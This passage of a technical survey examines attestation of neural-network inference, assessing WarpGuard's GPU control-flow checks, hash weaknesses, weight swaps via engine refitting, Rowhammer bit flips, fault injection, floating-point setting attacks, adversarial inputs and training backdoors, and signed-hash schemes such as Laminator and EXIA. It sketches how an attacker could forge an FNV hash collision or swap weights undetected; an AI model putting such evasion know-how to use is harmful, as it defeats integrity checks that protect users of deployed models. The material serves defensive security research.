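Lindenmeier and colleagues reproduced the return-address attack by Guo and colleagues. A kernel calls a function, sum1, which adds 1 to a buffer and has an array that an attacker can overrun. The attack overwrites the return address so that sum1 returns into another function, sum2, which adds 10. The verifier accepted the normal run. In the attack, every block was known, but the verifier reported the jump from the end of sum1 to the start of sum2 because it was not in the graph.

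This is good evidence that the method can work on a GPU, but it comes from only one attack, on a program that the researchers had prepared for it. WarpGuard inserts recording code only into functions that the kernel could reach, so they added a call to sum2 that never runs. Without that call, sum2 would have left no records. A real attack that used the gadgets Guo and colleagues found in the CUDA library could also go unrecorded. The verifier might then notice only when the attacker returned to code that WarpGuard records.

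To measure the slowdown, the researchers ran eight neural networks with TensorRT, NVIDIA's inference software, including image classifiers, object detectors and a network that sharpens images. The networks took between 15.5 and 120 times as long to run when every basic block was recorded. ResNet-50, an image classifier, had the smallest slowdown and processed 20.5 images a second. YOLOv3-Tiny, an object detector, had the largest and processed one image every four and a half seconds. It produced about 1.2 million records per kernel launch, while most of the other networks produced between 1,700 and 42,000, and neither the program that collected the records nor the verifier could keep up.

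WarpGuard can also record only the start of each GPU function. This reduced the slowdown to between 1.9 and 6.9 times, and ResNet-50 processed 82.1 images a second. But it leaves out most of the path. If a kernel multiplies matrices in a single function, each warp leaves one record however many times it goes through the loops. This mode might also miss the return-address attack. The records would show the kernel starting, then sum1, then sum2, and a normal run could produce the same sequence if the kernel were allowed to call both functions.

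Most of the slowdown from tracing comes from the tools that insert the recording code. The GPU tool made small test programs take up to five times as long even when the inserted code did nothing, and the CPU tool had a similar effect. Hardware tracing can reduce the slowdown on the CPU to a few percent, but NVIDIA offers no public equivalent for its GPUs.

Isolation alone adds far less overhead. Schambach and colleagues ran a language model with 8 billion parameters on an H200 GPU and found that confidential computing added a throughput overhead of 35.0% to 62.8%, with lower figures for larger batches of requests. Catching memory errors directly may add even less. *CuSafe* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average slowdown of 13% on 44 GPU programs, including two Llama language models. Such a tool is designed to catch the corruption that makes hijacking possible, and launch attestation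 could show a remote user that it was installed.

### Gaps in the prototype

WarpGuard collects the CPU's trace but does not check it. Lindenmeier and colleagues leave that check to existing CPU schemes. The prototype's callsite policies are also empty, and it prints a list of launches for a person to inspect. The table's entries for the last three attacks therefore rest on an argument about what a finished verifier would do.

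The check on GPU jumps also has gaps. It accepts any destination after a call that uses an absolute address, and it lets a function return to any place that calls it. When a diverged warp comes back together, the verifier skips the check for that step because the graph does not always contain a direct jump from where each group was to where the groups meet.

An attacker who controls a kernel might also change or erase the evidence, because the records wait for the CPU in a buffer that the kernel can write to. GuaranTEE protects waiting records with a running hash, but Lindenmeier and colleagues found that computing one on the GPU slowed the work too much. They instead rely on emptying the buffer often and on the attacker not knowing where it is. On the CPU, the recorder runs in the same process as the program it monitors, so an attacker who took over that program might also be able to alter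 the recorder.

PyTorch and TensorFlow can generate kernels while a program is running. WarpGuard can't analyse these kernels in advance, so it has no graph to check them against. It also excludes code that an attacker injects into GPU memory, although Guo and colleagues showed that such injection is possible.

WarpGuard's trusted computing base includes the operating system, the GPU driver and the CUDA software, so its evidence is not enclave attestation. The evidence might become part of an attestation if WarpGuard ran inside a confidential virtual machine, where a launch measurement can cover the operating system and driver. Lindenmeier and colleagues expect their method to work on servers with separate GPUs, but they did not test it there or with a GPU in confidential mode.

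### What the kernel hash covers

WarpGuard's defence against altered kernels depends entirely on the hash that identifies each kernel. WarpGuard is designed to compute this hash from the position and opcode of every instruction. The opcode specifies the operation, such as adding or copying.

An instruction contains more than its opcode. Guo and colleagues show a 16-byte instruction that puts a constant into a register, with separate fields for the opcode, the register and the constant. Suppose the compiler writes the 1 that sum1 adds as a constant inside the add instruction. An attacker who edits the stored kernel can change the 1 to 10 and get the effect of sum2 without hijacking anything. The instruction keeps its position and opcode, so the hash does not change, and neither does the path.

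In their security discussion, Lindenmeier and colleagues write that the hash covers all instruction bytes and would therefore catch an attacker who changes the code but keeps its control flow. This contradicts their descriptions of the design and the prototype, which mention only positions and opcodes. If those descriptions are right, the hash would not catch changes that affect only constants or registers.

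The hash function is also a poor choice. The prototype uses the 64-bit version of FNV-1a, which starts from a fixed number h and updates it for each input byte b:

h ← (h XOR b) × p mod 2⁶⁴.

XOR flips the bits of h wherever b has a 1, and p is a fixed prime number. In *The FNV Non-Cryptographic Hash Algorithm*, Noll, Vo and colleagues, two of whom helped invent the function, advise against using FNV where it must be infeasible to find a second input with the same hash. The argument that WarpGuard detects altered kernels assumes that no such input turns up.

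An attacker could construct one because each step is reversible. Multiplying by an odd number modulo 2⁶⁴ can be undone, so anyone who knows b and the new h can calculate the old h. The attacker writes malicious instructions into the kernel and leaves room for filler instructions that don't affect the result. The filler has to bring h back to the value it had at that point in the original kernel. The attacker computes h forwards from the malicious code through about four billion possible first halves of the filler, and backwards from the required value through about four billion possible second halves. This gives about 2⁶⁴ pairs, and on average the two halves of one pair will give the same h where they join. A well-equipped ordinary computer can do this.

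A better hash would fix both problems. *SAGE* applies SHA-256 to the whole kernel, and WarpGuard would need to do so only once per kernel, since it already stores each result for later launches. Some instructions contain absolute addresses that can differ between runs, so the hash would have to treat those separately. However, because WarpGuard stores the result, it would continue to report the old hash if an attacker changed the code in GPU memory after the first launch.

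### Swapping one model for another

Even a perfect hash of the kernels would not cover the weights. This matters for the example Lindenmeier and colleagues use to explain kernel substitution. A robot has several models, and an attacker replaces its obstacle detector with another legitimate model that reports "no obstacle" for most images. They argue that the verifier would detect the swap because the policy does not list the other model's kernel hash for that callsite.

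But two models can use the same kernels. TensorRT compiles a network into an engine, which contains the kernels and usually the weights. NVIDIA's *Refitting an Engine* explains how a program can put new weights into an engine without rebuilding it. The builder must have enabled this option, and the new weights must match the old ones in number, type and layout. PyTorch's *Weight Refit* lists switching between variants of a model among the main uses of this operation.

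Suppose the attacker takes the weights of an obstacle detector that has the same architecture as the robot's but was trained to ignore people, and loads them into the existing engine. The robot's program still launches the same kernels from the same callsites, in the same order and with the same numbers of blocks and threads. Inside the kernels, the new weights can at most change which permitted jumps some threads take, and a graph check accepts any permitted jump. Every check of the robot's inferences would pass, so WarpGuard would not detect the swap.

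A partial exception is that TensorRT can build some of a network's constants, such as the coefficients of GELU, a common activation function, into a kernel. Two models with different built-in constants would have different kernels, but WarpGuard's hash might still be the same for both, because a constant inside an instruction affects neither the instruction's position nor its opcode.

A swap between models with different architectures is easier to detect, because the models usually differ in their kernels or launch settings. The verifier can still miss the swap if the policy isn't specific enough. The robot is supposed to change models as its task changes, and an inference engine may launch every layer of every model from one loop. The policy for that callsite would then have to allow the kernels of all the robot's models. To recognize the wrong model, the verifier would also need to know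 which one the robot should be using at that moment.

The attacker may be able to change the weights without using TensorRT. Guo and colleagues found that writing past the end of an array in one type of GPU memory can change data in another, so an overflow in a thread's stack might overwrite the weights directly. *GPUHammer* showed that physical bit flips in GPU memory can also damage a model. Lindenmeier and colleagues exclude data-only attacks inside the GPU because, to their knowledge, nobody has shown them to be practical.

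## Which wrong outputs come with a matching trace?

Suppose a robot's obstacle detector reports "no obstacle" while a person stands in front of it. An attacker may have swapped the detector's weights, a hardware fault may have ended a loop too soon, or the model may be bad at recognizing people in poor light. Of these causes, only the shortened loop is certain to change the program's execution path.

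Let f(w, x) be the output that the correct program f computes from the right weights w and the real input x. A wrong output y may equal f(w, x), because the model can give the wrong answer for x. Otherwise, something interfered with the program, its data or its result. Control-flow attestation can expose the error only if such interference occurred and changed the program's jumps.

### Errors that change the path

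An attacker who hijacks a return address in an inference engine could make the program skip a layer, so the next layer works on the wrong numbers. The control-flow graph does not contain that jump, so a check against the graph detects it.

An attacker can also skip a layer without causing a forbidden jump. The engine by Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis loops over the operations it reads from a model file. If a model has 50 operations and an attacker changes the stored number of operations to 49, the loop ends one pass early and skips the last operation, using only jumps that the graph permits. A graph check accepts this run, as it accepts the dot product that stops halfway, but a path check rejects it if the verifier knows that the model has 50 operations.

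Dessouky and colleagues list three things an attacker can overwrite to change a program's path: stored addresses, variables that decide which way a branch goes, and loop counters. Only overwritten addresses lead to jumps outside the control-flow graph, so detecting the other changes requires checking the path itself. Their hardware does not detect attacks on data that do not change the path, and they exclude physical attacks on the device. Physical attacks matter for neural networks because they can change an output without a software bug.

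### Skipped branches and skipped stores

A well-timed disturbance can make a processor skip an instruction. According to *DeepBaR* (2024), researchers first proposed fault attacks on neural networks in 2017. The first practical attack followed a year later and used a laser to skip instructions in activation functions.

In *Fault Injection on Embedded Neural Networks*, Gaine, Moëllic and colleagues (2023) used laser and electromagnetic pulses to attack a complete image classifier on a small 32-bit microcontroller. The network sorted small pictures of clothing into ten categories and, without faults, classified 77 of the 100 test pictures correctly. These experiments are a few years old and needed physical access to a simple chip, but they show which faults affect the execution path and which do not.

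One target was the loop that runs the 32 filters of the first convolution layer. At the end of each pass, a branch instruction sends the program back for the next filter. If the processor skips that instruction, it continues with the code after the loop, and the remaining filters never run. When this happened at the first filter, accuracy fell to about 10%, the level of random guessing. When the loop ended at the 17th filter, accuracy in simulations was still 75% to 82%, depending on the test images.

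After a very early exit, the network often repeated its answer to the previous picture, because the skipped filters had not overwritten the old results in memory. Gaine and colleagues point out that an authentication system with this fault could admit an unauthorized person right after an authorized one.

The graph allows the program to leave the loop, so a graph check would normally accept all of these runs. A path check that expects 32 passes would reject them, including those in which accuracy hardly changed. It would also catch a related fault, in which the processor repeats the instruction that increases the loop counter, so the program skips one filter and makes 31 passes. In simulations, this fault reduced accuracy by up to 20%, depending on the filter.

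These are inferences, because the experiments did not include control-flow attestation. The details would also depend on the recorder. If it logs every branch instruction as taken or not taken, a skipped branch may leave no entry, and even a graph check might detect the gap. But a fault could also hit the recorder.

Another target was an instruction that stores a neuron's bias. The fault replaced the bias with a very different number. Gaine and colleagues tested this on four neurons, one at a time. Accuracy fell from 77% to between 26% and 41% with the laser, and to between 35% and 56% with electromagnetic pulses. A fault in one neuron made the network answer "T-shirt" for about half of the pictures.

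The wrong bias did far more damage than leaving out the last 15 filters, but it changed no loop counts. It can flip later branches, such as those in a ReLU, but the graph allows both directions. A path check would detect the fault only if a branch flipped and the verifier already knew which way it should have gone.

The ReLU in this program contains both kinds of instruction. It tests whether a number is negative and, if not, branches past an instruction that stores zero:

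- If the processor skips the branch, it goes on to store zero in place of a positive number. The path changes, but only to another permitted route. *DeepBaR* uses this fault to force a ReLU's output to zero.
- If the processor skips the store, a negative number stays negative. The path through the ReLU is the same as in a correct run.

Gaine and colleagues tried to skip the store instruction in the first dense layer. The laser reduced accuracy only slightly, to 74%. Electromagnetic pulses reduced it to 61%, apparently because some also forced positive numbers to zero.

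An attacker does not always need to be near the device. *DeepBaR* cites attacks that skip instructions on Arm processors by using software to change the processor's voltage or frequency. Researchers have also studied faults in commercial inference hardware, as in *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026).

### Flipped bits in GPU memory

The weight-swap example showed that a model's weights can change without changing the trace. Replacing a whole model may require access to its files, but physical faults can damage the weights already in memory. The best-known way to cause such faults is Rowhammer, in which a program reads some rows of memory so rapidly that bits flip in a neighbouring row it has no permission to write to.

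The damage from a flipped bit depends heavily on which bit it is. Many models store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number, with one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the fraction. Flipping the lowest fraction bit of 0.5 changes it to about 0.5005, while flipping the highest exponent bit changes it to 32,768.

*GPUHammer* demonstrated this on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU, with its error-correcting memory (ECC) switched off. The targets were five image classifiers with 16-bit weights. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a single weight reduced every network's accuracy to roughly that of random guessing among 1,000 classes. These are the worst results from 50 attempts per network, each on a different weight, but about eight attempts were usually enough. Flips in fraction bits changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

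Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, did similar damage to the same models on the same type of GPU by changing code instead of weights. They used Rowhammer to gain access to all the GPU's memory, then disabled one branch instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic. Running times changed by less than 7%.

| Network | Accuracy before | After one flipped weight bit | After one disabled branch |
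|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% | 0.10% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% | 0.10% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% | 0.10% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% | 0.10% |

The first column gives the baselines for the weight flips. Those for the disabled branch differ by at most 0.02 percentage points.

The two attacks produced almost the same accuracy but would leave different evidence for a verifier. Flipping the weight doesn't change the GPU's code or loop counts, so a graph check would accept the run. Disabling the branch changes the code, so a new hash of the code in GPU memory would reveal it, though a launch measurement taken before the change would not. The altered code always takes the same route at that point, so a graph check would accept this run too if the graph permits that route. A path check might detect the attack, since the program should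 sometimes take the other route.

ECC was the standard defence against such flips, but it has become less reliable. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on four NVIDIA workstation GPUs that caused between about 73,000 and 378,000 flips per gigabyte with ECC off, compared with 16 in the *GPUHammer* experiments. ECC on these GPUs can correct one flipped bit in a block of 16 bytes and detect two, but it may treat three as a different, correctable error. The tests produced 387 double flips and two triple flips. With ECC on, the researchers still gained elevated privileges through an A6000.

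These results show a serious risk for anyone who shares a workstation GPU, but they are weaker evidence about attested services on data-centre hardware. *GPUHammer* found no bit flips on an A100, which has a different type of memory. It also notes that NVIDIA's confidential mode prevents this attack by giving a whole GPU to one virtual machine, since the attacker's data has to be next to the victim's in memory.

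Language models can be just as fragile. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, simulated flips in three models with 8-bit weights. They used five methods to choose 64 bits each, then flipped one bit at a time and tested the models on 1,140 multiple-choice exam questions. These are the results for the method that did the most damage to Mistral and Llama:

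| Model | Correct answers before | Bits that cut accuracy by at least half |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 64.1% | 62 of 64 |
| Llama-2-7B | 47.1% | 1 of 64 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 54.4% | 0 of 64 |

Llama looks much more robust than Mistral here partly because of the test. With four options per question, random guessing scores 25%, only 47% below Llama's normal result. Flipping the bits the method chose ruined Llama's ability to predict text in nearly every case. Gemma was more robust, although another method found three bits that, when flipped, at least halved its accuracy too.

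Most random flips do little harm. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) flipped about 3 in every 10,000 weight bits of a small language model, OPT-125M, in 500 trials, and 26 ended in severe failure. Deliberately chosen flips are more dangerous. *TFL* (2026) cites one attack in which a single flip severely compromised models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. Another attack it cites makes a model give incorrect but fluent answers, so a user might not notice anything wrong.

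Damaged weights can sometimes change loop counts. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) describes bit flips that make mixture-of-experts models generate text endlessly. The token loop's count grows with the text, so the trace would add little to what the user can already see.

### Altered inputs and overwritten outputs

An engine can also run correctly on the wrong input. If an attacker replaces the camera's picture with an older one of an empty room, the loops normally make the same number of passes because both pictures have the same size. The same is true if an attacker replaces a prompt with another of equal length. A prompt of a different length would change the counts, but the verifier would need to know the original length to notice.

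Encrypting the prompt does not help if an attacker exploits a bug inside the enclave and changes the prompt after decryption.

Outputs are vulnerable in the same way. After the network computes its scores, an attacker who can write to memory may replace them before the enclave encrypts the answer. The attacker might not even need to change the scores, because a classifier usually picks a class number and looks up its name in a table. If the attacker changes the entry for class 4 from "person" to "shadow", the network still recognizes the person correctly, but the robot receives the wrong word. No jump depends on that word until another program acts on it, so even a path check of the inference would accept the run.

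### Changed arithmetic settings

The same instruction can also give different results for the same numbers, because processors have settings that control how they round floating-point results and, on some units, how many digits they keep. An enclave should reset these settings when the host calls it.

Alder, Van Bulck and colleagues (2022), in *Faulty Point Unit*, found that five of the seven SGX runtimes they studied did not properly reset the processor's floating-point settings when an enclave was called. A runtime is the support code that prepares the processor before an enclave's main program runs. A program without administrator rights could therefore choose these settings and then call the enclave. The enclave's code and memory stayed intact, so its launch measurement stayed the same.

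They tested the effect on a network for reading handwritten digits, which ran inside an SGX enclave and normally recognized all 100 test digits. One build of the enclave used the x87, an older floating-point unit with adjustable precision, and the other used the compiler's default, the newer SSE instructions, whose precision is fixed.

| Build | Settings chosen by the host | Correct digits |
|---|---|---|
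| x87 | Full precision, any rounding | 100 of 100 |
| x87 | Single precision, rounding to nearest or up | 4 of 100 |
| x87 | Single precision, rounding down or towards zero | 8 of 100 |
| SSE | Any rounding | 100 of 100 |

The third row has 8 correct answers only because the network classified every picture as a 2 with those settings, and eight of the pictures showed a 2. In the SSE build, changing the rounding altered the network's scores by less than 10⁻¹⁵ on average, too little to affect any prediction.

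The severe result therefore depends on an unusual build. But compilers can use the x87 for certain high-precision numbers even in programs that otherwise use SSE. Intel, Microsoft and Fortanix have since fixed their runtimes. The first fixes to two of them were incomplete, and Alder and colleagues could still make x87 calculations return "not a number" instead of a result.

Control flow was not recorded, so we can only infer how useful a record of it would be here. The low-precision run executes the same arithmetic instructions and loops over the layers as the correct run. Its different results may change which later branches are taken, as with the faulty bias, but only a verifier that knew the correct path could notice.

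The problem extends beyond Intel processors. In 2021, Alder and colleagues found that Keystone, which HPCCFA runs on, also let the host choose the rounding setting. HPCCFA's counters would not reveal the change, because a multiplication adds the same amount to them however the processor rounds its result.

### Faithful runs of a flawed model

A run that nobody has tampered with can still produce a wrong answer. In the clothing experiments, the network misclassified 23 of the 100 test pictures before Gaine and colleagues injected any faults. ResNet50 gets about a fifth of its test pictures wrong on an undamaged GPU. All these errors would come with the trace the verifier expects.

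Some of the errors may come from bugs in the software. The clothing network classified 91% of the full test set correctly before the researchers converted it to 8-bit numbers for the microcontroller. On the chip, its accuracy ranged from 77% to 88%, depending on the test pictures. Gaine and colleagues found that the inference library sometimes produced numbers too large for their format, which may have contributed to the loss. The verifier would not detect such a bug, because it derives the graph and expected paths from the same faulty program.

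Attackers can also exploit a model's mistakes without interfering with its execution. An adversarial input is one that someone has altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong. Consider a very simple detector that looks at 784 pixels, with brightness between 0 and 1, and reports a person if

s = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ > 0.

Suppose every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1, and a picture of a person gives s = 0.5. An attacker darkens each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens each pixel that has a negative weight by 0.01. Each change lowers s by 0.001, so the 784 changes together lower it by 0.784. The score becomes −0.284 and the detector reports that nobody is there, though the picture looks almost the same. If the attacker does this by putting a patterned sticker in front of the camera, the altered picture is the camera's input. A verifier that reran the detector on it would get the same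 path and the same answer.

A backdoor is a fault that a model learns in training. The model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a small mark in the corner of a picture. *FooBaR* (2021) showed that skipping instructions during training can plant a backdoor. A trace of the training run might have revealed some of the skipped instructions. But once the model is in use, the backdoor is part of its official weights. Those weights would match their published hash, and every inference would follow its expected path, including those that trigger the backdoor.

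Better execution evidence would not solve these problems. Even a complete record of every jump, input, weight and intermediate number would prove only that y = f(w, x), and that proof is valid even if f(w, x) is the wrong answer. The program does not contain the right answer, so the verifier can compare the output only with f(w, x).

Huang, Kao and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for enclaves in *EXIA*, treating bugs triggered by legitimate inputs as reliability problems instead of security violations. That makes sense for deciding what an attestation scheme should detect, but it doesn't protect the person in front of the robot. Detecting such errors requires information from outside the run, such as tests of the model or a second sensor.

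### When a data attack also disturbs control flow

Control-flow attestation may still catch more attacks on data than this suggests, because an attacker on the network cannot change a weight directly. According to Ammar and colleagues, control-flow hijacking and data-only attacks both require a memory bug that permits illegal writes. Exploiting such a bug may disturb the program's jumps even if the attacker only wants to change data.

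This is a good argument when the attacker hijacks the program to make the change. Guo and colleagues showed that attackers can redirect a GPU kernel, and a redirected kernel could overwrite the model's weights. Later traces would look normal with the new weights, but the jump that led to the overwrite would not be in the graph, so the verifier would detect it as long as the recorder covered that code.

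Some bugs leave a sign in the trace even without hijacking. If a server copies the 1,100-byte request from the earlier example one byte at a time, the loop runs 1,100 times. A graph check would accept this, but a verifier given the 1,000-byte space limit could reject any higher count. But servers usually copy with a library function that moves many bytes at once, so the count would be less precise, and some recorders would skip the library entirely.

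Other bugs leave no sign in the trace. If a program does not check a list position chosen by the user, one ordinary store instruction can write a number far outside the list, without any extra loop passes or unusual jumps. The attacker who overwrote the stored password with "hello" needed only this kind of bug.

Weights stay in memory between requests, so an attack during one request can cause wrong answers to later ones. Suppose an attacker's request hijacks the server on Monday and changes a weight. A user who sends a question on Tuesday gets a wrong answer with a normal trace, and the verifier can detect the attack only by checking Monday's trace as well. The continuous recording by Morbitzer and colleagues would include both requests, whereas a scheme that attests one inference at a time might miss the attack.

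The argument fails completely when the attacker does not need a bug in the recorded program, as in three attacks that do not make the engine take a forbidden jump. A Rowhammer attacker uses a different program to change the weights. The host in the floating-point experiments chose the settings before the enclave ran. Someone can also supply the wrong model file before the engine starts.

Control-flow attestation protects best against a remote attacker who exploits bugs in the inference software, provided it covers the software's whole running time. It protects much less against the machine's operator, who can interfere without exploiting such bugs and is one of the main parties an enclave is supposed to guard against.

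### Which checks detect which causes

This table assumes that the launch measurement covers the engine but not the weights, and that the recorder covers the affected code and remains intact. For the path check, it also assumes that the verifier knows the correct path for the right weights and the input it believes the engine received. This last assumption is generous when the path depends on data.

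| Cause of the wrong output | Launch attestation | Graph check | Path check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone loads a different engine | Detects it | Only if the engine makes jumps outside the graph | Only if the path differs |
| An attacker hijacks a jump | No | Detects it if the jump is outside the graph | Detects it |
| An attacker shortens the model's list of layers | No | No | Detects it |
| A loop ends early | No | No | Detects it |
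| The processor skips a branch instruction | No | Usually not | Detects it if the path changes |
| The processor skips a store instruction | No | No | Only if a later branch changes |
| Someone replaces or corrupts the weights | No | No | Only if a branch or loop count changes |
| Someone replaces the input | No | No | Only if a branch or loop count changes |
| An attacker overwrites the output after the last branch | No | No | No |
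| The host changes the arithmetic settings | No | No | Only if a branch changes |
| The real input is adversarial | No | No | No |
| The model learned a backdoor in training | No | No | No |
| The model makes an ordinary mistake | No | No | No |

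## What evidence ties an output to one model and one input?

A hash detects a swapped model or input, which a path check rarely does. An enclave can hash the model, the input and the output, and put the hashes in the data field of its attestation report. Asokan, in *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*, describes such a report as a certificate that something came from software with a particular hash. The signed values are only as reliable as that software, so other schemes add evidence that nothing interfered with it during the run.

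### Signed hashes

*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to small classifiers running in SGX enclaves. It runs PyTorch through Gramine, a layer that lets ordinary programs run in SGX. Gramine lists the hash of every program file the enclave may load, and the launch measurement covers this list, so the verifier knows which code computed the signed hashes.

The enclave signs hashes of the model, the input and the output. A user who has the model's published hash can check all three without seeing the weights, which the provider may want to keep secret. The provider also can't deny later that its enclave produced the output.

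Laminator hashes each file while copying it into the enclave, then works only from the copy. If it hashed a file on disk and read it again later, the host could replace the file in between.

This evidence would expose the swap of the robot's obstacle detector, because the replacement's weights have a different hash.

Duddu and colleagues measured the overhead of attestation on two models for each of three tasks: predicting income from census records, classifying film reviews, and estimating age from face photographs. The times for inference alone include loading the model.

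| Classifier | Model size | Inference alone | Added with a hardware report | Added with a software signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, small | 0.05 MB | 0.75 ms | 29.67 ms | 0.88 ms |
| Income, large | 1.2 MB | 7.87 ms | 29.04 ms | 6.56 ms |
| Reviews, small | 3.69 MB | 54.17 ms | 29.54 ms | 11.05 ms |
| Reviews, large | 7.60 MB | 101.05 ms | 44.35 ms | 17.13 ms |
| Faces, small | 36.95 MB | 229.39 ms | 90.86 ms | 67.87 ms |
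| Faces, large | 58.96 MB | 352.29 ms | 126.52 ms | 102.10 ms |

The hardware report takes 23 to 32 milliseconds regardless of the model. To avoid this delay, the enclave can create a signing key at start-up, have the hardware attest to the public key once, and then sign each result itself in under 5 milliseconds. Hashing the model accounts for most of the remaining time, and took about 97 milliseconds for the largest model.

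At that speed, hashing a language model with 16 gigabytes of weights would take about 26 seconds, so a service would have to hash the weights once, when it loads them, and reuse the result. The signed hash would then describe the weights as they were at loading, which may have been days before the inference.

Laminator also can't use a GPU, and its data has to fit in the enclave. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to language models in a confidential virtual machine on Intel TDX with an NVIDIA H100. Its evidence includes the GPU's attestation report, which does not cover GPU kernels. For a chat, the signed values also cover the conversation so far and the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

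For training data, PAL\*M uses a multiset hash, which gives the same value for the same records in any order. A chained hash would differ from run to run because training programs read records from disk in random order. The extra time stayed below 11% for common operations, such as fine-tuning or testing a model. For a dataset kept on disk, Asokan reports 68% extra time for attesting the make-up of the data, which is needed only once per dataset.

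At least one commercial service offers something similar. Tinfoil (2026) publishes a cryptographic commitment to its models' weights, and the user's software can check on each request that the server is using those weights.

When a model samples its answers randomly, signed hashes don't prevent a provider from choosing among them. Laminator's signed values for an inference include no nonce. A dishonest provider could ask the model the same question 20 times and return only the answer it liked best. That answer would have a valid signature, because the model did produce it from that input.

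### Attesting a model's accuracy

The same method can cover any property that a program can measure. For accuracy, the enclave runs the model on a test set of N examples, each with an input x and a correct label y, and computes

A = (number of examples for which M(x) = y) / N.

It then signs A together with the hashes of the model and the test set. In tests by Duddu and colleagues, this added at most 0.35% to the running time because a single report covers thousands of inferences.

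The model's hash links this report to later answers. The larger review classifier was right about 86% of the time on the test set, and a user who receives an answer signed with the same hash knows that it came from a model with that test result. This gives the user some protection against the ordinary mistakes that no record of the execution can reveal. The user still can't tell whether a particular answer is wrong, and the accuracy may be quite different for reviews unlike those in the test set.

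A provider could also choose an easy test set. Duddu and colleagues suggest that a trusted organization should certify standard test sets, so that the verifier can recognize them by their hashes. A provider might still have trained the model on the test questions. A separate attestation identifies the training data by its hash, and an auditor with access to both datasets could look for overlap.

Laminator's design also includes attestations for fairness and robustness. The fairness example compares how often the model gives a particular answer to members of two groups. For robustness, the enclave slightly alters copies of the test examples to mislead the model, then measures its accuracy on them. Low accuracy would indicate that the model is vulnerable to adversarial inputs, at least of the type tested.

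### When the signatures are valid and the answer is not

In the earlier example, an attacker's request changed a weight on Monday and a user got a wrong answer on Tuesday. If the server hashes its weights only when it loads them, the enclave signs that answer together with the hashes of the original model and the question, and all the checks pass.

The risk is realistic because inference software is large and has had serious bugs. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) cites disclosed vulnerabilities in PyTorch, TensorFlow and a common way of loading model files. It also cites attacks on routers, which choose among several models on the same server. If an attacker manipulates the router, a small model may answer a request meant for a large one, even though neither model has changed.

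### Hashing everything that enters the enclave

EXIA, the system by Huang and colleagues, looks for the request that began an attack. Following Ammar and colleagues, they argue that every memory attack begins with an unintended write, meaning that data the user did not expect enters the enclave. The hardware stops outsiders from changing a weight or a return address directly, so they have to send data that makes the program change it. If the enclave started in the right state and received only the expected data, no such attack can have occurred.

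EXIA keeps a chained hash of all external input, built the same way as the launch measurement. The user's software computes the same chain from the data the user sent and compares the two.

The recorder has to survive an attack on the program. AMD SEV-SNP provides four privilege levels inside one virtual machine. Huang and colleagues put the recorder at the highest level, the application below it and the guest operating system at the lowest. The recorder copies each input into a buffer that the operating system can't reach, hashes it, and only then lets the application read it. A malicious request's hash is therefore in the chain before the request takes effect, and an application hijacked by the request can't access the recorder.

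Two further measures stop the host from bypassing the recorder. A flag marks each input as new, and the application stops if the host tries to make it process a buffer without that flag. The recorder also hashes what the operating system returns, such as the contents of a file, when the application requests a service.

This method can detect data-only attacks that leave no sign in the control flow, such as the "hello" attack on the password check. EXIA's chain would contain the hash of the entry that overwrote the stored password, so a verifier who did not expect that entry would find a mismatch.

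Inference overhead was 1.15% to 18.30% on LeNet-5, a very small image classifier, and 0.53% to 2.58% on AlexNet, a larger one. It was lowest when the network processed pictures in large batches. Hashing took most of the extra time, at 1.51 milliseconds for each 4-kilobyte page. At that rate, hashing 16 gigabytes of weights would take more than an hour and a half, compared with 26 seconds at Laminator's speed. A faster hashing routine would probably solve this, and Huang and colleagues suggest hardware acceleration.

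A more serious limit is that the verifier has to know everything that entered the enclave. Huang and colleagues restrict EXIA to cases such as training on a public dataset, or a service where all users share their inputs. A typical chatbot server handles requests from many strangers, so Alice can't compute the expected chain without knowing about Bob's prompts. Hashes of his prompts would be enough, since the chain contains hashes, but Alice couldn't tell from them whether one of the prompts was an attack. A provider could give each user a separate enclave, but each enclave would have to load the weights separately.

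An expected input may also be harmful. If a downloaded model file exploits a bug in the engine and its hash matches the published one, the chain still matches. Flipped bits in memory do not enter as input, and Huang and colleagues exclude physical attacks.

Data-flow attestation goes further because the verifier uses the recorded inputs to work through the program itself. Huang and colleagues object that this usually requires special analysis tools or changes to the program, and that the results are often hard for others to verify.

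To check a neural network this way, the verifier would also have to redo every multiplication, which would give it the answer anyway. A more practical scheme would track only writes to important data, such as the weights or the output.

### Proof of execution on a small device

Proof of execution aims to show that one named operation alone produced the output. The verifier sends a challenge and names the operation. Trusted hardware or software on the prover then protects the operation while it runs, and signs the result only if the operation finishes.

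Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026), in *VECODI*, built such a scheme for neural networks on a microcontroller with Arm TrustZone. The secure world on their board has only 64 kilobytes of working memory, too little for their 76-kilobyte image classifier. Putting the inference code there would also mean trusting all of it with the device's keys. They therefore run the network in the normal world and use a small program in the secure world to protect it:

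1. The secure program checks the inference code and the model against a stored hash. It then locks the memory that holds them, so that other software can't reach it, and decrypts any secret layers.
2. When an authorized request arrives, it turns off interrupts, unlocks the memory and calls the inference code at a fixed starting point. The chip has a single core, so no other program can run until the inference code returns.
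3. The inference code reads the sensor and runs the network.
4. The secure program locks the memory again, erases the temporary data and signs the result. The signature covers the code, the model's identifier, the request's settings, a counter and the output.

The evidence relies on other software having no opportunity to interfere, not on a record of jumps kept by the secure world. This design keeps the trusted code to 1,523 lines, compared with 34,865 if the inference code ran in the secure world.

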